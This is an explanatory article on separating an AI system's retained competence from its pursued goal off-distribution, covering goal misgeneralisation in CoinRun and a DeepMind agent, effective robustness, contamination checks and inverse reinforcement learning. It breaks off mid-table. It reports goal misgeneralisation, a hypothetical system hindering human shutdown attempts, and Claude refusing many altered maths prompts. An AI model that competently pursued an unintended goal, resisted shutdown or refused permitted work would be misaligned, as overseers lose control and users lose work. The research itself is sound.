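# Measuring how well AI competence generalises beyond the training distribution

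## Why competence and goals are measured separately

A machine learning system acquires its skills from data or from trial and error. The situations its training data came from, and how often each occurred, make up the training distribution. In use, the system also meets situations that were absent from this distribution or much rarer in it, which researchers call off-distribution. In these situations, it may lose its skills and do nothing sensible, or it may keep them and use them for a goal that nobody intended. It scores low on the intended task in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from that score alone how much competence the system kept.

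### Policy, reward and return

The distinction is easiest to make precise in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system (the agent) takes actions in an environment and collects rewards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a compact set of definitions. A policy is the rule by which the agent acts: for every situation it fixes the probability of each available action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, depending on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, the expected return of a policy π is

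V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E stands for the average over everything random in the environment and in the policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the environment as a collection of levels, such as mazes with different layouts, and the training distribution as a set of probabilities over those levels. Deployment brings a different set of probabilities. To leave the training distribution is to enter conditions where levels that hardly ever came up in training are common.

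The policy in these definitions contains no goal. The training procedure uses the reward function to select a policy, and only the policy remains after training. Any claim about what a trained agent pursues is therefore an interpretation of its behaviour or inner workings.

### The CoinRun agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising one sequence of moves does not help. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way skilfully through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin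 and ran on to the right-hand end.

The designers trained the agent to collect the coin, which was the intended objective. The agent's behavioural objective, the reward function its behaviour appears to optimise, was something like "move right". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but does not pursue the intended objective.

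Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had almost no reason to prefer the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised this observation in a theorem. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible return. If the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour is no larger than that shortfall, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as a successful result of training. In practice, even a small share can make a difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

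Even in this simple game, it took further testing to identify the wrong goal. The coin had always been beside a wall, so "go to the wall" fitted the agent's behaviour as well as "move right" did. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network's second output, the critic, estimates future reward, and its estimates peaked just before the wall. The network's actions and its reward estimates had therefore come to depend on different substitutes for the coin.

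Langosco and colleagues did not measure how much of the agent's skill survived the move. They counted how often agents died or got stuck, but only in the training environments. Their evidence that the agent stayed competent after the move is that it kept reaching the far end of the level. This is convincing for CoinRun, where anyone can watch the screen and recognise good play, but it does not give researchers a number to compare across systems.

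### Two axes of robustness

*2-D Robustness* (Vladimir Mikulik, 2019) proposes splitting robustness into two axes: capability, which is how far a system's skills carry over to new situations, and alignment, which is how far the goal it pursues there still matches the intended one. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working off-distribution. The note came out of Mikulik's work with Evan Hubinger and others on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 report about trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. The split also applies to agents that do no such search, and the CoinRun result doesn't depend on the agent doing one.

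Mikulik pointed out that more robustness is not always better when capability and alignment are separate axes, as it would be on a single axis. Capability robustness is good only to the extent that alignment is robust too, and for some systems people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. An agent that falls into the first pit and one that runs expertly past the coin both earn no reward, but only the second has brought about an outcome its designers did not ask for.

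Competently pursuing the wrong goal is harmless in a video game. Mikulik's example of a harmful case is a system capable enough to hinder human attempts to shut it down, provided that its skills extend to situations in which people make such attempts. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence risks accidents, whereas an agent that pursues a wrong objective can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. If developers mistake a wrong objective for a lack of skill, they will naturally respond with more training of the same kind, which may make the agent better at pursuing that objective.

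CoinRun is only one game, and it would matter less if agents rarely behaved coherently off-distribution. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some in one training stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24. For each agent, they fitted one score per object and used the scores to predict its choices in pairs they had held back. The predictions matched the more frequently chosen object 90% of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. The mazes are deliberately simple, but Brown and Young studied this question because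 today's leading AI systems also go through several stages of training, some of them intended to shape the system's values.

### Whether one axis is enough

A robot that plans its movements by search can fail in capability without also failing in its objective. In a new environment, it often does badly on the reward function its programmers wrote into it, because its search is too weak to find a good plan. This example came up in the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, after a reader asked for a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. It was a better example than the first one offered, an image classifier that mislabels a picture. The reader had asked why such a mistake would not count as a failure to pursue the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately.

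The commenter who gave that example also conceded an objection to it. Suppose an observer sees only the robot's clumsy movements, assumes that the robot plans perfectly, and infers a reward function from what it does. The inferred function will differ from the one the programmers put in, and the robot's incompetence will look like a strange preference. The reader naturally concluded that if nobody can divide a policy into a goal and a way of planning for it, two axes offer no advantage over one.

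In reply, the commenter narrowed the claim, saying that separating observed behaviour into skill and goal requires additional assumptions, but that people often have additional information. They can often tell when another person fails through incompetence, and they can run experiments on an AI system, for example by changing the prompt or fine-tuning it (giving it a little further training). This seems right, and the permeable wall in CoinRun was one such experiment. But the robot is an easier case than most because its reward function is written in its code, whereas a trained neural network contains no such line of code. The second axis is useful where the extra information exists, and the amount varies between systems.

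The commenter also argued that researchers should want to know which kind of failure they are looking at, because capability failures seem more benign and might disappear as systems grow, while alignment failures might get worse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a similar distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into bias, a consistent tendency towards the same wrong outcome, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. In the Qwen3 family of language models, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share held steady or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks on a toy task, imitating an optimisation procedure, and found that bias fell faster than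 variance as the networks grew.

Those results support half of the guess. Incompetence shrinks with scale, but on hard tasks it need not shrink faster than consistent error does. The two splits also differ, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time out of ignorance adds to the bias without necessarily having a wrong goal. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly argues that the study's technical definition of incoherence doesn't match the word's ordinary meaning.

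### A proposal for measuring capability robustness

Mikulik acknowledged that his two axes had no obvious measurable counterpart. Robustness treated as a single quantity, by contrast, has a clear metric, the difference between on-distribution and off-distribution performance on the intended objective.

Later definitions made the idea more precise but did not provide a way to put a number on it. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) calls an agent "capability robust" if it performs well on its behavioural objective even off-distribution. One commenter objected that it is unclear what counts as "well". Another expected performance to rise smoothly with computing power, data and model size, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) removes the vagueness by defining an agent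 as robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift in the distribution. This definition is exact and useful for proving theorems, but it can't be used to grade systems that are less than optimal.

A commenter with the user name William_S had replied to Mikulik's note with a procedure that would give a grade. It has three steps:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, to find the reward that the system appears to pursue off-distribution.
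2. Train a new system until it does as well on that reward as the original system.
3. Count the training steps that the new system needed.

Let R be the inferred reward, π the policy under test, and πₖ the fresh system's policy after k steps of training. The measure, called steps to match, is the smallest k for which V(πₖ) ≥ V(π), where V is a policy's return under R in the new conditions. For the CoinRun agent, R would be something like a reward for moving right, and the count would show how much training a fresh system needs to run through levels as well as the agent does. If the agent fell into the first pit, a fresh system would match it after very little training. The calculation leaves out the coin by design. William_S wanted to use the count to compare systems and find out which was more capability robust.

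He wanted a measure of competence that depends less on human judgement and is closer to the system's own capabilities and categories. A person grading CoinRun play will look for things people notice, such as clean jumps. If an agent's goal is less familiar than running to the right, the grader may not know what good play looks like. The resources needed to reproduce the agent's performance do not depend on the grader's taste in the same way.

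William_S also considered training the new system without the reward, by behavioural cloning, which means imitating the original's actions directly. He doubted that this would work as well, because it is less clear when the copy has become as competent as the original. He tentatively suggested using a discriminator, which is a second model trained to tell the two apart.

The comment is a few sentences long and leaves the main choices open, including which goal to use and what counts as matching. The number of steps to match means little if R is not the goal the agent was pursuing. Inferring the goal with IRL requires an assumption about how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best pursuit of that goal, which is close to the quantity the procedure is supposed to measure. Two agents can also match on average return, the obvious criterion, yet fail in quite different levels, and the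 average depends on which off-distribution levels are tested.

The unit of training effort must also be chosen. A training step may be one action in the game or one update to the network's weights, and a larger network or a better learning algorithm may need fewer of either. William_S did not specify whether the new system should train in the new conditions, where the original never trained, or in the old ones. The number of steps therefore depends on the new system as well as the tested one, so comparing two tested systems requires at least that the same kind of new system be trained to match each. Even then, if one tested system pursues an easy goal almost perfectly and the other pursues a hard goal moderately well, the difference in steps reflects both the difficulty of the goals and the skill of the systems.

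## Scores on the intended task in new conditions

Most research on robustness follows a simpler procedure than the one William_S proposed. Researchers keep the intended task, change the conditions and compare the new score with the old one, which requires no theory of what the system pursues. How much the comparison reveals depends on what they changed and whether the conditions were new to the system.

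### What can change between training and test

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the main kinds of distribution shift in terms of probability. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, the distribution of the data has two parts. P(X) determines how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) determines the correct answer to a given input. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a classifier that learned about dogs from photographs taken on grass might be given a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which "dog" is still the right label. In a semantic shift (or concept shift), P(Y | X) changes. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that is shown a fox, which looks much like a dog but needs a label that the classifier never learned.

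For an agent, the environment's dynamics can also change. The dynamics are the rule that determines which situation follows from an action. On an icy floor, a robot sees the same room and has the same errand, but the same motor command carries it further. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, they kept the dynamics and the reward the same and changed only the layouts.

### Whether the conditions are really new

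Researchers can look up what a model was trained on if it learned from one small, documented dataset, but they rarely can if it was trained on much of the web. This difficulty motivated *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text. Researchers used to build off-distribution tests from categories absent from the training set, but web data has no closed list of categories, so nobody can verify that a category is absent. An input can also be off-distribution for one model but not for another, because each model has its own training data.

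One way around the problem is to study a model whose training data is fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then added typos, which were new to the model, and controlled the size of the shift by changing the percentage of words affected. A limitation is that the result concerns a toy model, while large models have seen many typos.

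For large models, researchers mostly try to rule out contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by which precaution fails to prevent it. Keeping a test private prevents direct contamination, where the model trains on the test items. Privacy does not help if the source material is public, as with a private medical test built from published case reports. A model can answer a forecasting question from memory if the event happened before its training data ended. Finally, a new and private item can still fall within the training distribution if it follows a pattern so common there that the model can skip the reasoning the test was designed to measure.

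### Fresh tests and checks for leaks

Test items written after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends, cannot have been in that data. Coding tests often use such items. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and scores the model's code change with the tests that came with the original fix. Its tasks have been public since late 2023, so models released later may have trained on them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) therefore automated the collection of new tasks and built a benchmark of 294 of them from 169 projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced another version of SWE-bench, with continuous updates.

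*Harness or Model?* (2026) sets out a careful protocol of this kind. The researchers accepted only contest problems that appeared after 2 March 2026, leaving a 30-day buffer after the latest documented cut-off among the models they studied, 31 January. Before each run they checked which model the provider was serving, because a silent switch to a model with a later cut-off would have invalidated the control. They also wrote private tasks containing canary strings, unique pieces of text that a model is very unlikely to produce unless it has seen the tasks. They did not test whether the models could produce the strings, and they claimed only what documented cut-offs and private storage can establish.

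Fresh tests also go out of date quickly because, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, public datasets soon enter the training data of later models. Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI described a stricter design at a July 2026 workshop, which the research organisation FAR.AI summarised in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Her group gives a model the set-up of a real biology experiment with an unpublished result, and grades the model's prediction against that result.

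Researchers can also probe a model directly for leaked items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search for leaks in a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that experts had screened. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Reproducing a short fix is weak evidence on its own, since a good programmer might write the same lines. A better check compares how often models reproduce benchmark fixes and similar code from elsewhere. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models reproduced the benchmark fixes far more often.

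Unlike leaks, faulty tests lower scores. OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name not mentioned in the task. Some of the apparent incompetence was therefore due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By October 2026, researchers had reviewed all 731 of its public tasks and repaired the defects they found. The systems they tested on the repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks.

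Many test makers publish some items and keep the rest private, because a leak into training data should raise scores on the public ones. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored 68.3% on 30 public items and 72.0% on 112 private ones. The author rightly does not treat this as proof that nothing leaked, because the public items may have been harder. Comparing many models gives better evidence, since a leak that affected only some of them would make those models stand out. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, included 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from public and private items correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public items.

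### Altered versions of known problems

Researchers can change existing problems and see whether a model still solves them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reviews this work, much of which uses school mathematics. In GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test that generates variants of such problems from templates, adding one clause that only looked relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. Later models still have this weakness. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an irrelevant clause in graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the model reasoned at length before answering. The clause did not change the correct answer or the worked solution, so harder economics cannot explain the extra errors.

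Other alterations make the problem harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes two sets of edits to difficult competition problems, from a test called MATH-Perturb. The original solution method still works after the simple edits, but the hard edits require a different and often more complex one. A drop in score on the hard edits may mean that the model had memorised a method, or only that the new problems are more difficult.

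A model can also lose marks by refusing to attempt a problem, which is no evidence that it has lost mathematical skill. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, altered with 13 mechanical text changes. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The leading models mostly kept their accuracy, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts and scored zero on those.

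### The generalisation gap and effective robustness

The simplest summary of such a test is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy in-distribution (on inputs like those in training) minus accuracy off-distribution. The trouble with the gap is that it depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction. They plotted both accuracies for many ordinary models, fitted a trend, and asked how far a given model lies above or below it. They called this distance effective robustness:

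ρ(f) = acc_off(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where f is the model, acc_in and acc_off are its two accuracies, and β gives the off-distribution accuracy that the trend predicts.

Suppose the trend predicts that a model scoring 75% in-distribution will score 60% in new conditions, and that a model scoring 90% will score 78%. With these invented numbers, two models compare as follows.

| | In-distribution | Off-distribution | Gap | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
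|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 68% | 7 points | 60% | +8 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 78% | −2 points |

Model B gives more correct answers in both conditions but is the less robust of the two. The gap leads to the same conclusion here, but the two measures can disagree. For example, two models exactly on the trend, at 75% and 90%, would have gaps of 15 and 12 points. The second would be more robust according to the gap, but both would have an effective robustness of zero because each does as well as expected from its in-distribution accuracy.

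The trend is usually not a straight line in percentages, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Researchers therefore stretch the scale near its ends, often with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and fit a line to the transformed accuracies. The invented trend above corresponds to logit(β) = 0.78 · logit(x) − 0.45.

A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because a change in training could lower its accuracy both on and off the training distribution and still lift it above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in off-distribution accuracy that an intervention causes. In their tests, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

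### The trend among image classifiers

The trend came out of an attempt to check whether a decade of progress was real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two popular image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, from the same sources and with the same labelling procedures. Researchers had tuned their models against the old test sets for years, and might have been fitting those particular images. Accuracy did fall on the new ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. (Recht and colleagues attribute most of this to what they call the distribution gap, and use "generalization gap" only for random sampling error.)

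The models kept almost the same order on the new test images, and those with higher original accuracy lost less. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so each additional point on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new one. If the models had been fitted to the old test images, the latest and most heavily tuned ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies on ImageNet nearly returned to their original levels.

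Taori and colleagues then compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the trend to 78 models that had no special robustness training. Most robustness techniques did not lift models above that trend on natural photographs, even if they worked against artificial noise or blur. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. The best gains on the rebuilt ImageNet test and similar sets were around one or two points, and some models with far more training data gained nothing.

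Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed how widely the trend holds in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 models. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on rebuilt versions of it, a straight-line fit to accuracy on the original test set, with both accuracies on a stretched (probit) scale, explained more than 99% of the variation in off-distribution accuracy. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training longer or on more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it.

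High in-distribution accuracy does not always predict high accuracy in new conditions. In one study, models classified images of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the test samples came from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy in-distribution ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these samples. Later work identified some of the causes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) showed that when models can rely on spurious cues, features that go with the right answer in training without determining it, a plot of models' accuracy in new conditions against their in-distribution accuracy can form a crescent instead of a line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) demonstrated that if the training data also contains wrong labels, the slope can turn negative, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse elsewhere.

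### When models learned from different data

Around 2021, models such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, seemed to break from the trend, with far higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, traced most of this advantage to the choice of baseline. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the in-distribution score, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when accuracy on YFCC images was used instead.

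This happens because ImageNet is not in-distribution for a model trained on YFCC. The model scores lower there than it would on familiar data, so the trend predicts a low off-distribution score, and the model exceeds it. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting off-distribution accuracy from both in-distribution scores, fitting a plane instead of a line. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00.

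Shi and colleagues' correction requires full knowledge of every model's training distribution, and they acknowledge that it can't be applied directly to large models with private training data. Most leading commercial systems are in this group.

Results can also depend on how effective robustness is defined. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) first defined it as off-distribution accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.978 with checkpoint maturity. When the paper instead used the difference between off-distribution accuracy and the value predicted by a trend, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85. Off-distribution accuracy had improved, but more slowly than the trend predicted. The 24 models were too similar in accuracy to estimate the trend precisely, but the correlation was negative with every usable baseline.

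### Language models and agents

How well the trend holds for language models depends on how far the test moves from familiar tasks. It holds well for new items of the same kind, as the close match between public and private items in *GIM* illustrates. It holds less exactly for rewording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), model rankings before and after changes to the prompt correlated at 0.82 to 0.97, depending on the change and on whether the prompt included worked examples. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that stability under rewording largely comes with competence at the task.

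More capable models are not always more robust. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words lowered accuracy more for larger models than for smaller ones on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but less on two other tests. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can be linear, bent or V-shaped, depending on factors such as model size and task. At the Seoul workshop, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton gave a similar warning about agents. On his benchmarks, accuracy had climbed steadily over recent generations of models while reliability had stayed nearly flat, and rewording a request still caused failures.

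The trend looks weakest when a language-model agent enters a new environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments, including an online shop, a simulated household and a question-answering task with search results. Skills carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Agents improved much less in environments they hadn't trained in. They gained between 15 and 79 points in their training environment, but their average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

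An agent's gain in its training environment also poorly predicted its gain elsewhere. Among the larger agents, the one trained on question answering improved least on its own task, by 15 points, but second most on the others, by almost 6. The one trained in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, improved by 22 points there, but its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports the same pattern in a partly different set of environments, where training in one environment often lowered success in others.

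These experiments do not strictly test the trend, because neither fits a line through many models trained on the same data. The agents learned from different environments, and Shi and colleagues found a single baseline misleading in that situation. A new environment also changes several things at once. Xi and colleagues connect the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge, observation format and available actions. An agent that plans well but issues commands in the wrong format scores as badly as one that cannot plan.

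### What a low score leaves open

A low score can be ambiguous, as it was for an agent that Shah, Varma and colleagues tested at the AI company DeepMind (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, where it must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner disappeared.

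When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. Its total reward was far below the 0 or 1 that an agent acting at random would usually earn.

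The agent with the misleading partner scored worse than a random agent, although by any ordinary judgement of how it moved, it had kept much more of its skill than the agent with the flipped view. Effective robustness would not correct this mismatch, because it only subtracts one score on the intended task from another. The run shows that the agent could still navigate and follow, but not whether it could have worked out the right order without a reliable partner.

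Similar cases occur with language models. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten examples of evaluating sums that contained two unknown variables. Each example included questions about the variables' values before the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. After the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer, 8. A grader who accepts only an immediate answer would mark this as an arithmetic failure.

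## Inferring what a system pursues from its behaviour

DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent lost reward by skilfully following a misleading partner. To credit that skill, a researcher has to say what the agent was pursuing, and "follow the partner" is a guess based on watching it. In a comment on Mikulik's note, William_S proposed inferring the goal with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead, but IRL itself depends on an assumption about how skilled the agent is.

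### How the calculation works

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). One is to build a system that imitates an expert, in which case a wrong reward function is acceptable if the imitation turns out well. The other is to find out what the observed agent is pursuing. Measuring competence falls under the second use, because the inferred reward becomes the standard for grading the agent.

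The calculation has four parts:

1. **Demonstrations.** The researcher records trajectories τ₁, …, τₙ, which are sequences of situations and actions. For the CoinRun agent, these would be runs through levels where the coin has moved.
2. **A planner.** The researcher assumes a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including mistakes. For any candidate reward R, this rule gives the probability P(τ | R) of each trajectory.
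3. **A likelihood.** Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of everything the agent did if R were its reward: L(R) = P(τ₁ | R) × … × P(τₙ | R).
4. **A fit.** A computer searches for the R with the highest likelihood, usually within a limited family of reward functions.

Most IRL methods use one of three planners. The simplest is optimality, where the agent only ever takes the best available action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes better actions more often, with

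P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β says how closely the agent's choices follow value. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at a very high β it almost never makes a mistake. The third planner, maximal causal entropy, describes an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable.

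Maximum-entropy IRL, which dates from 2008, applies the same idea to whole trajectories. In an environment without randomness,

P(τ | R) = exp(G(τ)) / Z,

where G(τ) is the trajectory's return under R, and Z is the sum of exp(G) over every trajectory the agent could have taken. One extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The fit is easy to follow when R is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the candidate features for CoinRun are reaching the right-hand end and touching the coin, and the agent reaches the end in 90% of runs and touches the coin in 30% (these numbers are invented). To increase the likelihood, the computer raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the recordings than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any that occurs less often. With both weights at zero, the model predicts random play, which rarely reaches the end or the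 coin, so both weights rise. But an agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident. If a high weight on the right-hand end already leads the model to predict coins in 30% of runs, the coin's weight returns to zero, and the fitted reward depends only on reaching the right-hand end.

The same fit fails on recordings from the training levels because the two features always occurred together there. Only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, so the fit can't determine each weight separately.

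### What an 80% preference reveals

Suppose an agent chooses many times between two objects, A and B, and takes A 80% of the time. Under the Boltzmann planner, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β(R_A − R_B)). The observed ratio is 4, so

β(R_A − R_B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The choices determine this product but neither of its factors:

| Reward difference | β | Description of the agent |
|---|---|---|
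| 0.1 | 13.9 | Barely prefers A, but follows small differences precisely |
| 1 | 1.39 | Moderate preference, moderate precision |
| 10 | 0.139 | Strongly prefers A, but chooses clumsily |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is better or whether a fresh system has caught up with the tested one, so the steps-to-match criterion gives the same result in all three rows.

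Separating competence from preference matters when a researcher compares an agent's behaviour in two sets of conditions. Suppose the agent took option A over the alternative 95% of the time in training and takes it 80% of the time off-distribution. The product of β and the reward difference was ln 19 ≈ 2.94 in training and has fallen by about half. If β halved while the reward difference stayed the same, the agent has lost competence. If the reward difference halved while β stayed the same, the agent is as competent as before but cares less about A. A measure of capability robustness has to distinguish these two cases, and the agent's choices alone are not enough to do so.

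A negative β also fits. With β = −1.39 and a reward difference of −1, the agent prefers B but usually takes the other object.

### What several environments can settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two reasons why an agent's behaviour doesn't uniquely determine its reward function. They assumed that the agent acts optimally, so every action it takes must be at least as good as the alternatives. Each comparison puts a linear constraint on the reward function, and usually infinitely many reward functions satisfy all the constraints.

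Some of this ambiguity concerns only how people write the reward down. An agent that assigns four situations the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every environment like one that assigns them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the unit does not alter any decision. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also include the case of a reward that is the same everywhere. Every policy is optimal under such a reward, so no observation can ever rule it out. (Whether a system pursues anything at all is a separate matter, and measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness address it.)

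Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, but researchers can reduce it by changing the environment. It arises when two reward functions create different incentives but lead to the same behaviour in every situation the environment presents. "Fetch the coin" and "run right" could not be told apart during CoinRun training. Moving the coin distinguished them, and the permeable wall later distinguished "run right" from "go to the wall".

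Amin and Singh proved that well-chosen environments can remove experimental unidentifiability. If the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. If the environments must come from a fixed set, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that observing at least two experts who share a reward function, in environments that differ enough, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

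These results are encouraging because researchers can build test environments for most AI agents. But they assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment and, in Amin and Singh's case, that it does so perfectly. The second assumption presupposes the competence that an off-distribution test is meant to measure. If the agent becomes less competent in new conditions, either only a constant reward will fit its behaviour, or its mistakes will look like preferences, as with the robot that plans by search.

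### The argument that behaviour cannot separate skill from goal

Once the observer stops assuming that the agent is optimal, the ambiguity gets much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) made the argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about humans, but nothing in the formal part depends on that. It goes as follows:

1. An observer can learn at most the agent's complete policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer all of this, along with full knowledge of the environment.
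2. The policy comes from a planner p acting on a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. Any pair (p, R) with this property explains the behaviour exactly.
3. For every reward function, some planner produces π. The proof takes one line: let the planner output π no matter what reward it receives.
4. The policy therefore rules out no reward function. To infer R, the observer needs an assumption about p, and the policy does not supply one.

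Observing the agent in new environments cannot resolve this ambiguity, unlike Amin and Singh's experimental kind, because a complete policy already includes the agent's behaviour in all of them. Guessing wrong can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy an assistant follows when it does not know which reward it should maximise, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

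They give three pairs that reproduce any policy exactly. Let R_π be the reward function that pays 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other. Each pair implies a different verdict on the agent's competence:

| Planner | Reward | Verdict on competence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward | R_π | Flawless, since the agent never misses any reward |
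| Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward | −R_π | As bad as possible, since the agent loses a point at every step |
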